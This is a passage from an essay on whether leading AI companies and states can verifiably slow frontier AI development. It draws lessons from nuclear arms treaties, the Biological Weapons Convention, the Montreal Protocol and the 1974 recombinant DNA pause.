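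A more cynical explanation is that the leading companies want a slowdown to protect their position. Amodei does write that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without losing commercial advantage. Expensive audits and licences are hardest on small competitors, but a speed limit on the most advanced models mainly holds back the leader, because followers can keep going until they reach the same point. So a leader that supports a real speed limit is acting against its narrow interest, unless it expects to lose its lead anyway. For the same reason, the cynical explanation fits poorly with delays that a leader imposes on itself.

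The danger seems to have made the companies more careful about their own models, but their promises to slow down together have so far required little sacrifice. None of them has yet shown how it would respond if a rival actually held back.

### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that competition can make companies safer. In what it calls a "race to the top", one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and rivals copy it because they would otherwise lose staff, customers or good publicity. In the November essay, Amodei stresses that this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in those practices.

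Safety policies are the best evidence that AI companies imitate each other's safety measures. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with one by December 2025. Public pressure probably helped too, since sixteen companies had promised to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

The mechanism works best for practices that take little effort or attract people. A safety test that attracts recruits can be worth the effort, but a company that slows down loses its position, which also attracts investors and many recruits. Anthropic's own policy reflects this limit. The company promises to try to match a rival's better safeguard when that takes no more effort than it took the rival, but it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

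Companies can copy weaker promises as well, since a company that wants to relax its policy can point to its rivals as easily as one that wants to strengthen it. OpenAI added its clause about careless rivals ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and by the spring of 2026 all three leading companies had policies that made some safeguards depend on what competitors did. Nothing shows that one change caused the next.

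Critics also argue that Anthropic has to race to lead by example. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, and that some of them think it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public. Amodei accepts a real tension, because the strategy works better for the leading company, but being ahead speeds up the field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall.

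Nobody can know for certain how AI would have developed over the past few years without Anthropic. If rivals would have reached today's capabilities a few months later without it, that speedup has to be weighed against the safety practices they copied from it. The tradeoff gets worse as AI speeds up its own development, because each month of acceleration then puts AI capabilities further ahead of what safety research can handle. The tradeoff would look much better if Anthropic used its lead to start a slowdown that others joined.

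### What would tell them apart

Anthropic will review its delay in January 2027, and Amodei says the company could extend it if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory. An extension would be stronger evidence of sincerity than the original delay, especially if a rival had just released a better model. Ending the delay on time wouldn't prove much either way unless Anthropic also published the standard its model had met.

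Anthropic's 14-day waiting period offers another test of whether it wants to slow down. A company that wants to slow down but fears being overtaken should lengthen its wait as rivals adopt their own. If rivals did so and Anthropic's wait stayed at two weeks, its support for a wait of 60 to 90 days would seem less sincere. OpenAI and Google have clauses that relax their safeguards when rivals are careless. They could show the same willingness to slow down by replacing those clauses with promises to slow down when rivals do.

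How companies use the models they withhold matters more than how many they withhold. A company could look restrained by keeping a powerful model off the market for a year, yet pull ahead by using it to build the next one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes both pausing internal training and withholding releases as pacing, but only a pause in training necessarily slows research. Embedded evaluators could check which models a company's researchers are using.

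The clearest test would be for one leading company to pause in a way its rivals could verify and were free to exploit. Anthropic has written that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. If it kept training at full speed after OpenAI and Google had stopped, that statement would prove empty. If it also stopped, and didn't resume even when it could have taken the lead, its rivals would have good reason to trust its next promise.

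## What earlier limits on dangerous technologies show

Rival states rarely limit their arms in ways that others can check. Most arm without any agreed limits, even though arming is expensive. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals don't more often agree to arm less and keep the savings. Fear that the other side will cheat in secret is the usual explanation, but it can't be the whole one, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors go wherever they liked.

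One argument is that inspections can reveal too much, because someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

Suppose a state gains 6 if it cheats undetected and loses 4 if it is caught, so it complies only if the chance of detection is above 60%. The other state gets 5 from keeping the agreement. Attacking would be worth 2 to it without inspections, and what its inspectors learn adds 0.4 for every ten percentage points of detection. Any level of inspection between 60% and 75% then satisfies both states. If the inspectors learn more, and each ten points adds 0.6, attacking becomes the better choice above 50%, and no level works. Satellites that caught more than 60% of cheating on their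 own would rescue the agreement, because nobody would need inspectors. (These numbers are invented.)

Inspections can fail to reassure other countries even when there is no active weapons programme to find. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

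Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships for more than a decade without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, and spies could see it in the shipyard. Talks on armies and aircraft failed. A factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers, so a limit would have required inspectors. Britain didn't want them to discover how few weapons it had.

The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study make up almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. We can't infer from that figure how much of the arming this trade-off caused, since other obstacles were present too. But their explanation fits well with which weapons the powers managed to limit.

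### Nuclear limits that both sides could count

Talks on freezing American and Soviet nuclear forces failed in 1964. By 1972, when the two countries concluded the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), each had satellites that could count the other's missile silos. The agreement limited launchers instead of missiles because the satellites could see launchers.

Satellites were less useful for monitoring intermediate-range missiles, whose launchers could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, for example, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, but the United States left it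 in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no limits* (2026) describes the last of these agreements, New START. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, compared with about 12,000 at the height of the Cold War. The two countries inspected each other's bases and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons over 15 years.

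Even so, Russia and the US each still have around 4,000 warheads in total, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. The high limits probably made the agreements easier to keep. A country that secretly deployed 100 extra warheads would have had about 6% more than it was allowed, which would hardly have changed the outcome of a war. If the limit had been zero, the same 100 warheads would have given it a monopoly.

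Governments had motives for arms control besides fear of nuclear war. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that governments negotiate to gain an advantage, and that the Nixon administration did so in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) adds that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Selfish motives needn't weaken a limit, but each side has to keep finding the limit useful.

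New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for another year, but President Trump wanted a better treaty that included China, and China, with an estimated 600 warheads, refused to negotiate. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia were holding no talks on the subject. According to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the leaders of all three countries agreed in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Half a century of limits had made the American and Russian arsenals much smaller but did not guarantee another agreement.

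### A germ-weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no system for verifying compliance. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, says that American and Soviet negotiators removed many of the strong points in earlier British drafts.

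The United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972, as Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Around the time of that announcement, the Soviet government decided to build a large programme around powerful new biotechnologies, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*.

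Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that the Soviet bioweapons programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention for nearly two decades. Besides five military sites, it used nearly 50 institutes and production facilities that were officially doing civilian work. Outsiders learned its full extent only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. The first of those defections came 17 years after the treaty opened for signature, while in Fudenberg and Koh's main example, a truce could survive a detection lag of about six years.

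A lack of inspections can also make an honest state look guilty. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes an American deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely suggested the United States had a secret programme. The campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped, and the Soviet Union had no inspectors to correct it.

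The Biological Weapons Convention survived the discovery of the Soviet program. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) counts 188 member states and notes no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the treaty's first 50 years. The treaty may have survived partly because the Soviet Union gained so little by cheating. Its germ weapons didn't free it from the threat of American nuclear retaliation, so the United States could discover the cheating very late without having lost a war because of it. If a state took 17 years to discover a rival's secret AI project, the rival might already have a decisive advantage.

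### Replacing the gases that damaged the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerator and spray-can gases that were destroying the ozone layer. It has since phased out almost all production of the substances it controls, and every member of the United Nations has joined.

A small number of chemical companies made most CFCs. The largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986, and companies like it could expect to sell the replacements. Customers wanted cold food and didn't much care which gas kept it cold. A cheater therefore gained only the difference in cost between CFCs and their replacements, and gained it gradually.

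The protocol also restricted members' trade in these gases with countries outside it. If staying outside saves a country 3 units but loses it 0.2 in trade for each country that joins, it will stay out while there are fewer than 15 members and join once there are more. Trade penalties can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, in which enough early members give the rest a reason to join.

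Scientists can also detect cheating by measuring the air, without inspecting every factory. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

But some of the replacement gases strongly warm the climate, so countries agreed in the Kigali Amendment of 2016 to reduce those as well.

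### A pause by the researchers themselves

In July 1974, a group of prominent American biologists asked colleagues to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The pause lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, recommended that most of the research continue under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed many of them as the danger proved much smaller than some had feared.

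The biochemist Paul Berg, who led the group, writes that the moratorium was "universally observed" (Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg was an organiser, and nobody inspected laboratories to confirm his claim. Still, the field was small, its members knew one another, and they gave up only a few kinds of experiment for a few months.

Money soon made restraint harder. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic gene-cloning technique in November 1974, during the pause. Both inventors named in the application, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed the call for restraint. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, and laboratories were soon racing to clone the insulin gene.

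In early 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified, apparently by mistake. The laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the results until early March, and found that one of its clones contained part of the rat insulin gene. The breach lasted only a few weeks, but that was long enough to get a result that laboratories had reason to race for. The laboratory eventually destroyed the clones, and the university investigated only after rumours spread.

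Berg doubts that the same approach would work as well for newer controversies, partly because they so often involve economic self-interest. Like the 1974 letter, *Pacing the Frontier* is a warning from the people doing the work. But its signatories asked for the means to slow down, while the biologists had actually stopped.

### The same four questions about AI

| Limit | Main actors | Visibility of the activity | Gain from cheating | Time before a breach pays off |
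|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear treaties | Two states | High for silos, lower for mobile missiles | Small while limits are high | Years |
| Biological weapons ban | Many states, but two led the negotiations | Low | Uncertain | Years |
| Montreal Protocol | Many states, few producers | High, since the gases stay in the air | Modest | Gradual |
| Recombinant DNA pause and rules | A small field of researchers | Low to outsiders, higher to colleagues | Scientific credit, then profit | Weeks or months |
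| Self-improving AI | A few leading companies, two leading states | High for large data centres, low for algorithms | Possibly decisive | Months, and shrinking |

AI compares well with the earlier cases only in its small number of actors and the visibility of its hardware. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a coalition could restrict trade in them as a penalty, much as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that the strongest verification systems for three types of nuclear agreement had no known major failures, although weaker earlier systems had some. It gives cautious grounds for optimism that similar verification could work for AI development that uses huge amounts of computing power.

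Most other AI research looks more like Soviet biology, with dangerous and harmless work in the same buildings. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. There is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they happen.

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off also looks severe for AI. An inspector who can tell how fast a company is improving its models may also learn how it does so, and Anthropic redacted METR's report for this reason. A government would also worry that inspectors could help a rival sabotage its data centres. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector who reveals only whether a state is complying, much as the sensor at the missile factory did. Iraq's experience shows why a state might not believe the inspector was neutral.

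Software can also be copied. Inspectors can watch a country cut up a missile, but a company that deletes a model in front of them may have another copy elsewhere. If someone steals or publishes the model, the number of groups that have it can grow overnight.

AI also offers more commercial gain. Warheads earn nothing, so both superpowers could save money by having fewer. AI companies that accepted limits would lose revenue, and no safer product can fully replace a more capable model in the way that a new gas replaced CFCs. The failed talks on aircraft are a closer comparison, since the same industry served civilians and the military. Coe and Vaynman note that banning all mechanised vehicles would have made cheating on land forces easier to see, but the powers would also have lost their tractors and lorries. A ban on all large training runs would similarly be easier to check than a limit on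 dangerous ones, but people would lose much of what they want from AI.

The greatest difference between AI and earlier dangerous technologies is that AI research can speed itself up, because each new model can help to build the next. Warheads don't help to build more warheads, so a secret factory that makes 50 a year has made 250 after five years, or 16% of the New START limit. A secret AI project that doubles its capability every year is 32 times as capable after the same period.

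The speed at which a rival could cheat needn't by itself rule out an agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring gives away no military secrets, rivals can always find a level of monitoring that makes an agreement work, however fast a cheater could arm. With perfect monitoring, the honest side would notice cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. But with AI, the honest side would also need to restart development at once. A company that had moved its researchers to other work, or a country that had stopped building data centres, would lose time it might not recover.

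### Were the successes easy cases?

States may agree to give up only what they don't much want. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile states will ever limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. It also argues that the US government tends to overlook breaches to protect the negotiations. If so, the threat of retaliation that sustains a truce in the models would be weaker in practice.

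Looking only at famous successes could therefore be misleading. Suppose states try to limit 20 technologies of little use and 80 valuable ones, and succeed with 15 of the first group and eight of the second. Someone who studied only the 23 successes would see many encouraging cases, even though just one in ten attempts to limit a valuable technology had succeeded.

The four cases partly fit this suspicion. The United States already had nuclear weapons when it gave up germ weapons, CFCs had substitutes, and the nuclear limits left both sides able to destroy each other. Recombinant DNA was very valuable, but scientists paused only a small part of the work for a short time. But usefulness is partly a matter of opinion, and the Soviet Union invested heavily in germ weapons just as the United States was abandoning them.

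Battleships are a better counterexample. Naval powers valued them highly and still limited them until the mid-1930s, when political changes in Germany and Japan led those countries to abandon the treaties. Coe and Vaynman's comparison of nuclear talks is also useful because it includes a failure in 1964 as well as a success in 1972. Missiles were still useful in 1972, but satellites had made them much easier to count.

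In 1964 the Soviet Union also had far fewer missiles than the United States, so a freeze would have kept it behind. By 1972 it had largely caught up. China gives a similar reason for staying out of nuclear talks today, and a country that is behind in AI could object to a freeze on the same grounds. The leading country would not want to give up its lead by letting the other catch up first.
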